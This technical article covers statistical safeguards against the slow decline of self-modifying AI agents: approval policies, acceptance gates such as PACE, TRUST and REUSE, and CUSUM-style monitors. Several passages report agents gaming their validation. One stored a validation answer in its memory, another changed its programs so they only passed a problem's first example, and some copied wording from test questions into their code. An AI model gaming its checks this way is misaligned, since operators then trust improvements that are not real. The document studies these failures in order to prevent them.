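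Feng and colleagues compared six approval policies. Blind approves everything, and Fixed approves nothing after the first model. Reset tests each proposal against the latest approved model, and Baseline tests it against the first. BAC and BABR require a proposal to be acceptable compared with every model approved so far. They test it against these models from oldest to newest and stop at the first failure.

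BAC is named after the error rate it controls, the bad approval count, which is the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent time steps. An approval is bad if the new model is not an acceptable update to some previously approved model, so the second update in the example above would count. Feng and colleagues limited the count to 0.2 in a window of 15 steps, which still allows about one bad approval every 75 steps. The limit does not restrict how much harm each bad approval does.

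BABR instead controls a pair of ratios, the bad approval and benchmark ratios. A benchmark is an approved model that has also passed a test of superiority, with no margin, over the previous benchmark. The policy limits

expected bad approvals / expected (1 + new benchmarks)

and the same ratio with bad benchmarks, meaning those that are not truly superior, in the numerator. A manufacturer that achieves real improvements can therefore take more risks with later updates. Feng and colleagues put benchmarks in the denominator because the number of approvals is easy to inflate.

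### Steady decline, and decline after improvement

In the simulation designed to produce bio-creep, ε was 5 points. Each proposal was 2.5 points (ε/2) worse on one measure and 1.25 points (ε/4) better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Over 200 time steps, Reset approved about nine updates and lost about 7 points on both measures. BAC and BABR approved about one update each and stayed within about a point of the original.

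The table gives sensitivity in percent for this simulation and three others. Specificity followed much the same pattern. The columns for bad approvals give the highest expected number in any window.

| Policy | Steady decline: final | Steady decline: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Growing data: average | Large improvements: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
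| Fixed | 78.8 | 0 | 69.7 | 0 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
| Blind | not given | not given | 71.1 | 15.00 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Reset | 71.5 | 1.18 | 80.1 | 0.02 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Baseline | 77.9 | 0.06 | 74.9 | 6.30 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| BAC | 77.8 | 0 | 79.9 | 0 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| BABR | 77.7 | 0 | 79.9 | 0 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

In the steady decline, Baseline did as well as the stricter policies, so a single comparison with the first model was enough. Baseline failed in the second simulation, where the proposals improved for 15 steps and then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten steps. Once the approved model was much better than the first, Baseline let it lose most of that gain. Reset did well in this simulation, probably because the proposals fell far enough below the latest approved model to fail Reset's test.

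The same thing could happen in the running example if the agent improved from 90% to 95% and then declined to 90%. A comparison with the original version would show no loss. An operator who wants to protect improvements also has to compare with a good later version. BAC and BABR do this automatically because they require a proposal to be acceptable relative to every earlier version, including the best one.

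Each simulation had only 50 runs, so a zero in the table does not mean bad approvals never happen. In the steady-decline simulation, the gap between Reset and the other policies is far too large to be chance, but Feng and colleagues built that simulation to make Reset fail. It shows how bio-creep can happen but gives little evidence of how often real developers cause it.

### What the strict policies cost

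The last two columns of the table come from simulations in which most proposals were good. In one, a developer retrained a simple model as more patient data came in. All the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity between 95% and 96%, but some took longer to get there. Averaged over the run, BAC's sensitivity was about 10 points below Blind's and 1.5 points below Reset's. Most of BAC's shortfall therefore came from testing updates at all, and a little came from comparing them with every earlier model.

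In the other simulation, each proposal was 4 points better on both measures than the latest approved model. A policy that was slow to approve one improvement also delayed the next, because the developer built on whatever had been approved. BAC averaged 1.8 points below Reset and 3.7 below Blind. The study's text reports a 4% difference between the final models of BABR and Reset, but its results table shows practically none, with every policy except Fixed ending at about 80%. In both simulations, strict policies delayed improvements but didn't lose them permanently. If an agent made a useful proposal only once, rejecting it might lose the improvement for good.

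The guarantees for BAC and BABR assume a stable population, in which patients and data sources do not change over time. Feng and colleagues tested this assumption with models whose performance rose and fell in waves. When the models moved together, so that a worse proposal was worse at every moment, BAC still controlled its error rate. When the waves were out of step, a proposal that was worse on average sometimes looked better, and BAC approved some of these. Its final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the first model if it was never updated. Averaged over the whole run, BAC's sensitivity was about 2.5 points lower than the first model's.

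Agents work in a less stable environment than this theory assumes, because their tasks, tools and underlying models all change. Feng and colleagues also found that BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss of average performance. One possible solution they suggest is for human experts to do a full analysis every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy. For an agent, such a review would be a natural time to choose a new reference version.

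### Replacing the reference

A reference version becomes less useful with age. The agent may have improved so much that staying close to the original is no longer a meaningful standard. The reference may also stop working properly because a tool has changed or the provider has retired its language model. The second problem is more dangerous because a broken reference makes every later version look good. Fleming describes the medical equivalent. If bacteria have become resistant to the standard antibiotic, a trial can find a new drug just as effective when neither works. An operator can guard against this by also requiring a minimum success rate, such as 85%, regardless of how the reference performs.

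If the operator simply declared the current version to be the new reference, later comparisons would not count the losses so far. Lonkar proposes a bridge test, which compares the new reference with the old one before the operator switches. The new reference can be worse than the old one by at most a tolerance ρ, which the operator fixes in advance. The test needs fresh data and draws on the same error budget as the tests of ordinary changes. The operator also has to run it while the old reference still works, since almost any version would pass a comparison with a broken one.

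Suppose an operator starts with reference A₀ at a success rate of 90% and replaces it three times, by A₁, A₂ and A₃. Each bridge test has a tolerance of 1 point, and ordinary changes may lose up to 2 points from whichever reference is in use. Writing Q for the true success rate and A for the current version, the total change is a sum of four differences:

Q(A) − Q(A₀) = [Q(A) − Q(A₃)] + [Q(A₃) − Q(A₂)] + [Q(A₂) − Q(A₁)] + [Q(A₁) − Q(A₀)]

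The intermediate references cancel. If all the tests gave correct results, the first difference is at least −2 points and the other three are at least −1 point each, so

Q(A) − Q(A₀) ≥ −(2 + 1 + 1 + 1) = −5 points

In the worst case, the three new references succeed at 89%, 88% and 87% of tasks, and the current version at 85%. In Lonkar's general result, the total loss is likewise at most the margin for the current reference plus the sum of all the bridge tolerances, with a probability set by the error budget.

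An operator with a loss budget of 5 points has now committed all of it. A fourth replacement would need either a larger budget or a bridge test with zero tolerance, which the new reference can pass only with good evidence that it is at least as good as the old one. Consecutive comparison fails because it in effect replaces the reference after every change, adding another tolerance to the sum each time.

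The bound can be unnecessarily pessimistic because it ignores improvements. Lonkar's proof also works if the operator adds up the lower confidence limits from the bridge tests instead of the tolerances. If the test of A₂ showed an improvement of at least 0.3 points over A₁, that step would contribute +0.3 instead of −1, and the guaranteed minimum would rise from 85% to 86.3%.

Bridge tests need many runs. By the short formula used earlier, a new reference that is exactly as good as the old one needs about 14,100 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of passing with a tolerance of 1 point. If it is half a point worse, it needs about 56,500. Lonkar's method needs far more data because it makes no assumptions about how much the results vary, corrects for errors by the automatic evaluator, and reserves some of the error budget for an unlimited number of later tests. When the true difference is 10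 points better than the test requires, the first test takes about 85,000 observations and the hundredth about 232,000. If the difference were only 1 point better than required, these figures would be a hundred times larger, and the first test would take 23 years at 1,000 observations a day.

About four-fifths of those observations are for checking the evaluator. An operator whose tasks have an exact test of success can skip this check, and by the same formula the first figure falls to about 4,200 for a 10-point gap, or 420,000 for a 1-point gap. Even so, Lonkar's bound is more useful for tracking permitted losses than as a ready-made test. Lonkar has not tried the scheme on a real agent.

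The sum no longer holds if the tasks change between bridge tests. Suppose A₁ was 1 point worse than A₀ on the spring tasks, and A₂ was 1 point worse than A₁ on the autumn tasks. A₂ could be much more than 2 points worse than A₀ on the autumn tasks, because nobody compared A₀ with A₁ on them. If A₀ still runs, the operator can avoid this problem by testing it on the new tasks, so it makes sense to keep old references after replacing them.

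China's medical device regulator compares updated models with a reference version that changes only occasionally. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026), a manufacturer that retrains its model on new data has to submit the update for review if its performance differs significantly from the last registered version's. Minor updates do not change the reference, so many small losses can eventually add up to a significant difference and trigger a review. The rule's weakness is its reliance on statistical significance, because a model's score on a small test set could fall several points without the difference being significant.

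### Running the reference alongside the current version

Reusing the reference's old score takes less compute than running the reference again, and it can make the comparison more precise. If the operator has 30,000 past runs of the reference and adds 1,000 runs of the current version, the standard error of the difference is 0.96 points, compared with 1.34 for 1,000 new runs of each. Medical researchers call such old results historical controls. D'Agostino and colleagues prefer concurrent controls, in which both groups come from the same population and receive treatment under similar conditions. The extra precision is of little use if the tasks have changed since the operator collected the old scores.

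Running the reference version alongside the current one can reveal a decline that the current version's score doesn't show. Suppose the agent's success rate is still 90% after 50 days, but the tasks have become easier. If the reference version now succeeds on 95% of them, the kept changes have lowered the success rate on these tasks by 5 points, and the easier tasks have offset the drop.

Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, give this reasoning a standard form for medical AI. Learning is the new model's score minus the old model's score, both on the new data. Potential is the old model's score on the old data minus its score on the new data, so it measures how much harder the data have become. The change that an operator would see by scoring each model on its own data is then

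observed change = learning − potential

In one illustration, a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If the old model also scores 0.8 on the new data, learning is zero and the whole increase comes from easier data. In the agent example, learning and potential are both −5 points, so the observed change is zero.

Burgon and colleagues use the immediately preceding model as the old model, which suits medical models with a few large updates. An agent that changes daily would show learning of −0.1 points each day, which is too small to measure. The operator should therefore calculate both quantities using the fixed reference version as the old model.

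Their third measure, retention, is a weighted average of the new model's scores on earlier test sets. In a simulation with X-ray images, Burgon and colleagues froze most of a model while the images gradually changed. Its performance fell over four updates, but its retention stayed fairly stable, which indicated that the model was failing to adapt to new images and had not forgotten the old ones. In the study, each test set's weight fell by about 40% with each update. At one update a day, a test set from ten days earlier would have less than 1% of the weight of the most recent one, so a slow decline on old tasks would barely affect the average.

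Whether a change counts as a decline can also depend on which tasks are measured. Suppose the current version succeeds on 86% of the original tasks, down from 90% for the reference version, and on 88% of recent tasks, up from 85%. Burgon and colleagues point out that, for medical models, a loss on old data matters if the old population is still part of the intended use. The operator would therefore need to know how many users still bring the original kind of task.

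A concurrent control works only if the reference version has its own copies of the memory, tools and code. If it can read memory that the current version writes, or use tools that the current version has modified, it will pick up some of the same faults and the difference between the two versions will shrink. Fleming warns of a similar problem in drug trials when patients switch to the other treatment. Such switching is especially harmful in a non-inferiority trial, because the new drug passes if the two groups look alike.

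Sometimes the two versions cannot both do the same task. Two agents cannot both issue the same refund, for example, unless at least one of them works in a simulation. Lonkar suggests assigning tasks to versions at random in such cases. The operator then loses the benefit of pairing and needs the larger sample sizes for independent groups.

Running the reference every day doubles the number of evaluation runs, but detecting a slow decline does not require a daily comparison. If the operator in the running example runs the reference only every tenth day, the number of additional runs falls by 90%, and the agent can lose at most about one more point before the next comparison.

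## Testing each change before it is kept

An acceptance test can stop a harmful change before it replaces the current version, so the operator has nothing to undo. How well the test catches small losses depends on how many tasks the operator can run and which kind of error the test limits.

### What a greedy gate keeps

A greedy gate keeps any change that scores higher than the current version. The table shows how often it keeps a change that makes the agent worse, assuming the current version succeeds on 90% of tasks and each version runs on its own random sample.

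| True loss (points) | 40 tasks | 200 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 45% | 46% |
| 1 | 37% | 34% | 22% |
| 5 | 20% | 6% | 0.03% |

With 1,000 tasks, the gate rejects almost every change that loses 5 points. But it accepts a 0.1-point loss slightly more often with 1,000 tasks than with 40, because ties become rarer and a greedy gate rejects ties. A harmful change is even more likely to get through if the agent proposes several changes at once and the gate keeps the highest scorer. If eight proposals each lose 0.1 points, at least one of them beats the current version on 1,000 tasks about 86% of the time.

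*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested a greedy gate on small language models that revised their own prompts for school maths problems. The models' answers varied from run to run, and no large improvement was available. The gate reused the same 40 problems in every round. Depending on the model, it kept an average of 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of these did not improve accuracy on 120 other problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 points, but the largest lost nothing, so useless changes don't always do damage.

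Gao and colleagues describe a harmful change proposed by an agent that writes programs. The agent would finish once its program should pass the first example in the problem statement. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose and two fell. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the greedy gate kept the change. On 300 other problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. One of these problems was to find the smallest and largest possible number of days off in a Martian year. The changed agent wrote a program that counted only complete weeks when calculating the maximum, which is all that the first example requires.

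### Evidence as winnings from a bet

A stricter gate keeps a change only if the data reject the null hypothesis that it is no better. With an ordinary test, the operator has to fix the number of tasks in advance, because checking a 5% test ten times while the data come in raises the chance of a false rejection to about 19%. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

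The e-value, a different measure of evidence, is the payoff from a 1-unit bet against the null hypothesis. The payoff is never negative, and if the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1. A large payoff therefore means that either the gambler was lucky or the null hypothesis is false. If the gambler reinvests everything in a new bet on each observation, the payoffs multiply, and their running product is the evidence so far.

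ZayxShawn's gate, PACE, is a simple example. Like McNemar's test, it uses only the tasks on which the two versions disagree. If the proposed version is no better, it wins at most half of them. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets half of their wealth on the proposed version each time. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5, so the average multiplier is 1 if wins and losses are equally likely. The gate keeps the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough (1.5⁸ is 25.6), as are ten wins and one loss.

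The gambler may stop at any time because of Ville's inequality: when the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone looks. If many people played this game, each stopping on reaching 20, and more than one in 20 of them got there, their average wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible with fair bets. An operator can therefore stop early when the evidence is clear, or add more tasks when it isn't. In another of ZayxShawn's experiments, the agent started with one harmful instruction that it could remove. PACE kept only the removal of that instruction, and it needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy gate.

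The size of the bet affects power but not the error rate. If the gambler always bets half, wealth tends to grow only when the proposed version wins more than 63% of the tasks on which the versions disagree. In the running example, two versions disagree on about 6% of tasks, so a change would have to gain about 1.6 points for wealth to grow. Smaller bets can detect smaller gains, but slowly. Even with the best possible bet, a gain of 1 point typically takes about 3,600 tasks to reach the threshold, and a gain of 0.1 points takes about 360,000.

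### Limiting mistakes over a whole run

PACE limits the probability of error separately for each proposed change. If an agent proposes 200 worthless changes, the gate may still keep ten of them on average. To limit mistakes over the whole run, an operator needs an error budget that all the tests share. Statisticians call this problem online multiple testing, because the tests arrive one at a time and nobody knows in advance how many there will be.

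Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use the budget to limit the probability of ever keeping a change that is not an improvement. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. The kth test gets an error level αₖ, and the levels may add up to at most δ, the total budget. One suitable schedule is

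αₖ = δ / [k(k+1)]

With δ at 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the hundredth 0.0005%. The probability that at least one test falsely accepts a change is no more than the sum of the levels, which is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. If the tests are valid and the tasks keep the same distribution, the probability is at least 95% that every kept change is a real improvement, in which case performance never falls and bio-creep cannot happen.

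Raising the threshold with each test reduces power. In terms of bets, the tenth test requires a wealth of 2,200 and the hundredth requires 202,000. Wealth grows by multiplication, so the number of tasks needed rises much more slowly, to roughly 2.6 times what a 5% test needs at the tenth test and 4.1 times at the hundredth. An operator who can keep adding tasks may find this acceptable, but if the number of tasks per test is fixed, the gate will soon reject almost every change.

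In a 2026 revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues measured the effect in simulations of 40 proposals each, about 18 of which were improvements. Each test could use at most 512 noisy observations. When the larger improvements were easy to detect, their gate kept 5.03 improvements per run, compared with 5.36 for a gate that tested every change at the 5% level. When the improvements were weaker, it kept 0.32 per run, compared with 1.30. A single weak improvement had a 28.7% chance of passing at the 5% level and a 4.6% chance at the stricter level of the tenth test. A better test could have raised that 4.6%, but to no more than 14.6% with the same data.

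The stricter rule missed more improvements, but it reduced the share of runs with any false acceptance from between 3.4 and 4.0% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all of the difference came from changes with exactly zero effect, because even the gate with the 5% level kept a harmful change in at most one run in 2,000. The harmful changes in these simulations were fairly large, though. A test can hardly tell a loss of 0.1 points from no effect, so the stricter rule would prevent more harm in the running example.

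Gao and colleagues instead limit the share of bad changes among those kept. Their method, TRUST, defines a false evolution rate, which is the expected value of

unacceptable kept changes / all kept changes

with the ratio set to zero if the gate keeps nothing. TRUST holds this rate below a chosen budget q. With q at 30%, a run that keeps ten changes may contain about three bad ones. That is a much weaker promise, but it leaves more room for improvements, because a longer record of kept changes can absorb more mistakes.

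### How TRUST works

TRUST applies a non-inferiority test to each change, so a change is unacceptable only if it lowers performance by a margin ε or more, set to 10 percentage points in the main experiments.

Before each test, TRUST sets an error level

α = ρ × B × (R + 1)

where B is the unspent budget, ρ is the fraction of it to spend on this test, and R is the number of changes kept so far. There is also an upper limit on α. The test uses up α/(R + 1) of the budget, whatever the result. With q at 30% and equal shares over 30 rounds, each test costs 1 percentage point. The first test then has a level of 1% and needs an e-value of 100. After nine kept changes, the level is 10% and an e-value of 10 is enough. Kept changes with no effect also loosen the standard in this way, which is the kind of inflation that led Feng and colleagues to count benchmarks rather than approvals.

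A language model can raise or lower ρ based on the proposed change and the results of earlier rounds. It does this before the test begins, so a poor judgement wastes budget but does not break the guarantee. It is unclear whether this guidance helps. On one benchmark, the final score was 44.9% with it and 43.8% without it, and both figures had standard errors of more than one percentage point.

The test then runs both versions on the same tasks. Let D be the new version's score minus the current version's score on one task, and rescale it to Y = (1 + D)/2, so that a loss gives 0, a tie 0.5 and a win 1. The null hypothesis says that the average of Y is at most u = (1 − ε)/2, which is 0.45 for a 10-point margin. The e-value after m tasks is the product

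M = Π [1 + η(Yᵢ − u)/u], for i = 1 to m

where η is the fraction of the wealth that the gambler bets. If η is 0.5, a win multiplies the e-value by 1.61, a loss halves it and a tie multiplies it by 1.06. Ties count in favour of the change because no difference is better than a 10-point loss. Gao and colleagues compute the product for four sizes of bet and take the average, which is itself a valid e-value. TRUST keeps the change as soon as M reaches 1/α.

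The last step corrects for reused tasks. Each test draws up to 40 tasks from the same pool of 200, and the agent has seen feedback on many of them, so a bad change may look better than it is. TRUST makes the bet harder to win by replacing u with

u + ζβ

where ζ is the probability that the next task has appeared in an earlier round, and β is the strength of the correction. With β at 0.01 and half of the remaining tasks already used, the boundary rises from 0.45 to 0.455.

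The guarantee is proved by bounding what each test can add to the expected bad share. If a test keeps an unacceptable change when R others are already in place, the run will end with at least R + 1 kept changes, so this one adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the bad share. The test makes this mistake with probability at most α, so the expected addition is at most α/(R + 1), which is exactly the amount that the test counts against q. These amounts add up to at most q, so the expected bad share is also at most q.

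This proof assumes that, on reused tasks, the average of Y for an unacceptable change exceeds the original boundary by at most β. With the settings above, a change that truly loses 10 points or more must still lose at least 8 points on average on the reused tasks. Gao and colleagues do not explain how to determine the right β from data.

### How TRUST compared with other gates

Gao and colleagues also ran TRUST and three other statistical gates in the experiment where 45.59% of the greedy gate's kept changes were not improvements. The experiment used two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, and three benchmarks. HotpotQA has questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, DROP tests reading comprehension, and APPS consists of programming problems. Each combination of model and benchmark had five runs, and the table gives averages over all six combinations. It counts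 a kept change as bad if the change did not improve the score on 300 held-out tasks, which is stricter than TRUST's own definition. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from an earlier high during a run.

| Gate | Final gain (points) | Bad share of kept changes | Share of improvements kept | Maximum drawdown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% | 4.963 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 |
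| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% | 0.047 |

TRUST avoided nearly all of the greedy gate's losses and ended about a point higher. PACE did slightly better than TRUST on bad changes and drawdown, but its final gain was 2.4 points lower. TRUST's advantage over PACE therefore came mainly from keeping more improvements, and with five runs per combination, the estimate of that advantage is not very precise.

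Gao and colleagues deliberately weakened the starting agent, which left room for large gains. On HotpotQA, its instructions were to answer every question with the first title shown. Fixing faults like this can raise the score by many points, which probably explains how TRUST gained so much while rejecting 86% of the improvements. An agent that already succeeds on 90% of its tasks has few faults that large left to fix.

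TRUST's low share of bad changes is also due in large part to the small number of tasks per test. On pass/fail tasks with the default error level, even a change that loses no tasks must win at least five of the 40, a measured gain of 12.5 points, to reach an e-value of 100 in the first round. The margin allowed a 10-point loss, but 40 tasks could not provide enough evidence to keep a change on that basis.

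The results for other margins fit this explanation. In an experiment on HotpotQA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raising the margin ε from 10 to 15 points increased the bad share from 10% to 57.7% and the maximum drawdown from 0.02 to 5.3 points. At 15 points, ties alone provide so much evidence that a change with no effect would pass once the gate had kept a few others. With ε at zero, TRUST kept no changes.

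The Statistical Gödel Machine's poor results reflect both its strict guarantee and the weak test used to enforce it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guarantee. Gao and colleagues gave it a generous error budget, with δ at 50%, but the two versions together still kept only three changes in all their runs. By the formula in Wu and colleagues' paper, the Hoeffding test requires a measured gain of 32 percentage points on 40 tasks in the first round and 47 points in the tenth. An exact paired test, which Wu and colleagues used in an image-recognition experiment, would accept three wins and no losses in the first round, a gain of 7.5 points.

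### When the agent learns the test

Reusing validation tasks can do far more damage than TRUST's correction allows for. In a separate experiment by Gao and colleagues, an agent used the same 20 HotpotQA questions both to propose changes and to test them. After ten rounds with a greedy gate, its validation score had risen by 24.4 points, but its score on 100 other questions had fallen by 2.2.

One change stored a validation question about a Lady Gaga remix album in the agent's memory, along with the answer. The agent then answered that question correctly. But it looked up memories by matching words, so a question about a South Korean boy band's debut album retrieved the same entry. Retrieving a memory also limited how many source paragraphs the agent could read, so it no longer saw the paragraph it needed. The change lowered 13 test scores and raised none.

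This was an extreme case, because the agent could memorise the answers. Less direct feedback does less harm. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) compared agents that saw different amounts of detail about their validation results on video-understanding tasks. The average gap between validation and held-out scores was 2.0 points for agents that could not see the questions and 3.2 points for those given the most detailed feedback, while hand-written scaffolds showed no gap. Agents that could see the questions also copied wording from them into their code more often than chance would explain. In the more cautious set-up described in *VERSE* (2026), the agent learns its validation accuracy and which tasks its last edit fixed or broke, but never sees the tasks. Even then, validation accuracy can overstate the true score. In *RRSI* (2026), several earlier methods for improving scaffolds even left them scoring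 lower on unseen benchmarks than when they started.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, point out that the usual corrections for multiple testing do not solve this problem, because they assume that a proposed change does not depend on the test data. Under their method, REUSE, the agent learns only whether the gate kept each change, so it can learn about the validation tasks only through the sequence of decisions. The number of possible sequences is finite. If the agent makes one proposal per round and p changes were kept in the first t − 1 rounds, there are as many possible sequences as there are ways to choose p rounds out of t − 1. REUSE divides the error budget among all these sequences, so with probability 1 − α, every kept change is a real improvement, even though the validation tasks never change.

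Sun and colleagues tried this on a program that classifies types of forest, with 200 rounds and up to eight proposals in each. Over 30 runs with 2,000 validation examples, a greedy gate kept 75 changes that were not improvements, about a fifth of the total. REUSE kept no such changes, and neither did a gate that divided its budget equally among all 1,600 possible tests. But the equal-division gate's final gain was only 2.35 points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. The greedy gate gained 7.04 points, so its mistakes did little lasting harm in this experiment.

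REUSE becomes very strict over a long run. Suppose the agent in the running example proposes one change a day, the operator reuses the same 1,000 tasks, and the gate has kept ten changes by day 100. The error level is then about 2 × 10⁻²¹. If two versions disagree on 60 tasks, even a change that did better on all 60 would fail, because a fair coin gives 60 heads in a row with probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. An operator with a steady supply of new tasks should therefore use fresh ones for acceptance tests, which also removes the need to guess β.

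### Losses below the margin

Testing on fresh tasks does not stop losses smaller than the margin from adding up. Suppose the operator in the running example uses TRUST with a 10-point margin and 1,000 fresh tasks a day. A change that loses 0.1 points would pass almost every time, typically within about 150 tasks. After 100 such changes the agent would succeed on 80% of its tasks, but the false evolution rate would be zero because no single change lost 10 points. Gao and colleagues' lower bound on the final gain subtracts a loss of up to ε for each kept change, so it allows the same kε decline as any series of non-inferiority tests.

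Removing the margin prevents most of the decline but also most of the progress. On 1,000 tasks, a paired test at the one-sided 5% level would keep about 4% of changes that lose 0.1 points and 6% of changes that gain 0.1 points. The stricter levels of a shared error budget would reject nearly all of both. An agent that improves in small steps can make progress only if its gate also lets some small losses through, so the operator has to measure how those losses add up. An e-detector can also do this by applying the same kind of bet to the running system instead of a single proposal.

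## Monitoring the accumulated effect

A monitor accumulates evidence from day to day, so it can detect the combined effect of losses that are each too small for an acceptance test to catch. It needs only a daily success rate, which the operator in the running example already has.

Sequential change detection, the theory of such monitors, uses two measures of performance. The average run length is the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the time from the start of a decline to the alarm. Making a monitor more sensitive shortens both, so it detects declines sooner but raises false alarms more often.

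### Alarms on single days

The oldest monitor is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised in 1924 for factories. It raises an alarm when a single measurement is extreme. For the agent, the measurement is the day's standardised decline, x, which is the success rate's shortfall from 90% divided by the daily standard error of 0.95 percentage points. A success rate of 89.05% gives x = 1.

For an average run length of about 930 days, the chart must give a false alarm on an average of one day in 930. That puts the limit at x = 3.07, or a success rate of 87.1%. A sudden drop of three standard errors (2.85 points) triggers an alarm in about two days. A drop of one standard error takes 52 days on average, because the chart uses only the current day's result. Fifty consecutive days at 89% would be overwhelming evidence of a decline, but none of them would trigger the alarm.

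### Adding up small declines

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence. Page's detector, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), starts at S₀ = 0 and updates every day:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when the running sum S reaches a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k every day makes S tend to fall when nothing is wrong. Taking the maximum of zero and the updated sum keeps S from going negative, so a long run of good days can't offset a later decline and hide it.

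Suppose k is 0.5 and h is 5, and the agent succeeds on 89.3%, 90.4%, 88.6% and 89.0% of tasks on four successive days. The standardised declines are 0.74, −0.42, 1.48 and 1.05. The sum rises to 0.24, returns to 0, then rises to 0.98 and 1.53. If the success rate stayed at 89.0%, each further day would add 0.55 to the sum, and the alarm would be triggered on the seventh.

The software company SAS publishes tables of average run lengths for CUSUM. The tables assume that the daily results are independent and normally distributed, which fits an average over 1,000 tasks well. The table below compares some of these run lengths with those of the Shewhart chart, which can be calculated directly from the normal distribution.

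| Sudden drop (standard errors) | Drop in points | Shewhart chart, limit 3.07 (days) | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 931 | 931 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 415 | 142 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 196 | 38 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 52 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

At the same false-alarm rate, CUSUM detects a one-sigma drop in a fifth of the time a Shewhart chart takes. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster only for drops so large that one day of data is enough to detect them.

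The 931 days are an average, and individual runs vary widely. *Package 'spc'* (Knoth, 2024), the manual for a statistics package for monitoring charts, lists run-length percentiles for a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 3. SAS's table gives an average run length of 118 for this chart, but half of runs end in a false alarm within 82 observations, and one in 20 does so within 9. The spread is similar for h = 5, so an operator has roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first seven weeks.

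*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), which applies CUSUM to the inputs of machine-learning models, gives half a standard deviation as a common choice of k and four standard deviations as a common h. According to SAS's table, these values produce a false alarm about every 335 days. The study also uses a second sum to detect changes in the opposite direction. This could be useful for an agent too, since a sudden improvement may mean that the evaluator has broken, but adding the second sum halves the average time between false alarms.

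### A repeated likelihood-ratio test

The choice of k comes from comparing two explanations of the data. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed data under one explanation divided by their probability under another. Suppose x averages 0 before the change and δ after it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one day is then

log L = δx − δ²/2 = δ(x − δ/2)

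Log-likelihood ratios from successive days add up. If k is δ/2, where δ is the size of the shift to be detected, each day's contribution to CUSUM is that day's log-likelihood ratio divided by δ. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the resulting rule that k should be half of δ. Setting k to 0.5 tunes the detector to a drop of one standard error. When CUSUM reaches a threshold of 5, the data are e⁵, or about 148, times as likely if such a drop has happened as if it hasn't.

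The rule also goes back to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which collects data until the likelihood ratio clearly favours one of two explanations. CUSUM runs this test repeatedly. If the evidence for a decline falls to zero, the detector ends the test and starts a new one the next day. If the evidence reaches h, the detector raises the alarm. Restarting also means the operator doesn't need to know when the decline began. It drops earlier days when including them would weaken the evidence, so the sum on any day equals the evidence counted from the starting day that most strongly supports a decline.

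The Shiryaev–Roberts detector adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting days and does not pick out the largest. Written with likelihood ratios rather than logs, the two detectors differ only slightly:

CUSUM: C_t = L_t × max(C_{t−1}, 1)

Shiryaev–Roberts: R_t = L_t × (R_{t−1} + 1)

If three starting days are about equally plausible, Shiryaev–Roberts counts the evidence for all three. This suits a decline with no clear beginning.

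### How fast a detector can be

A fair comparison of detectors needs a definition of delay. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) points out that the existing definitions differ greatly in how they treat the time of the change. Gary Lorden's 1971 definition, the most pessimistic, takes the average delay for the worst possible change point and the worst possible data before it. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero when the decline begins, since a positive sum is already closer to the alarm threshold. The 10.4 days in the table above is therefore a worst-case average.

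Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, summarise the main optimality results. Lorden proved that CUSUM minimises this worst-case delay in the limit of rare false alarms, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal for any permitted rate of false alarms. In the running example, no detector with an average run length of 931 days can therefore find a one-sigma drop with a worst-case average delay below 10.4 days. Under Moshe Pollak's milder definition of delay, which averages over the data before the change, both CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts come close to the optimum. Shiryaev–Roberts is better for a change that comes long after monitoring begins, if the operator restarts the detector after each false alarm.

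For rare false alarms, the shortest possible delay is approximately

delay ≈ log(average run length) / D

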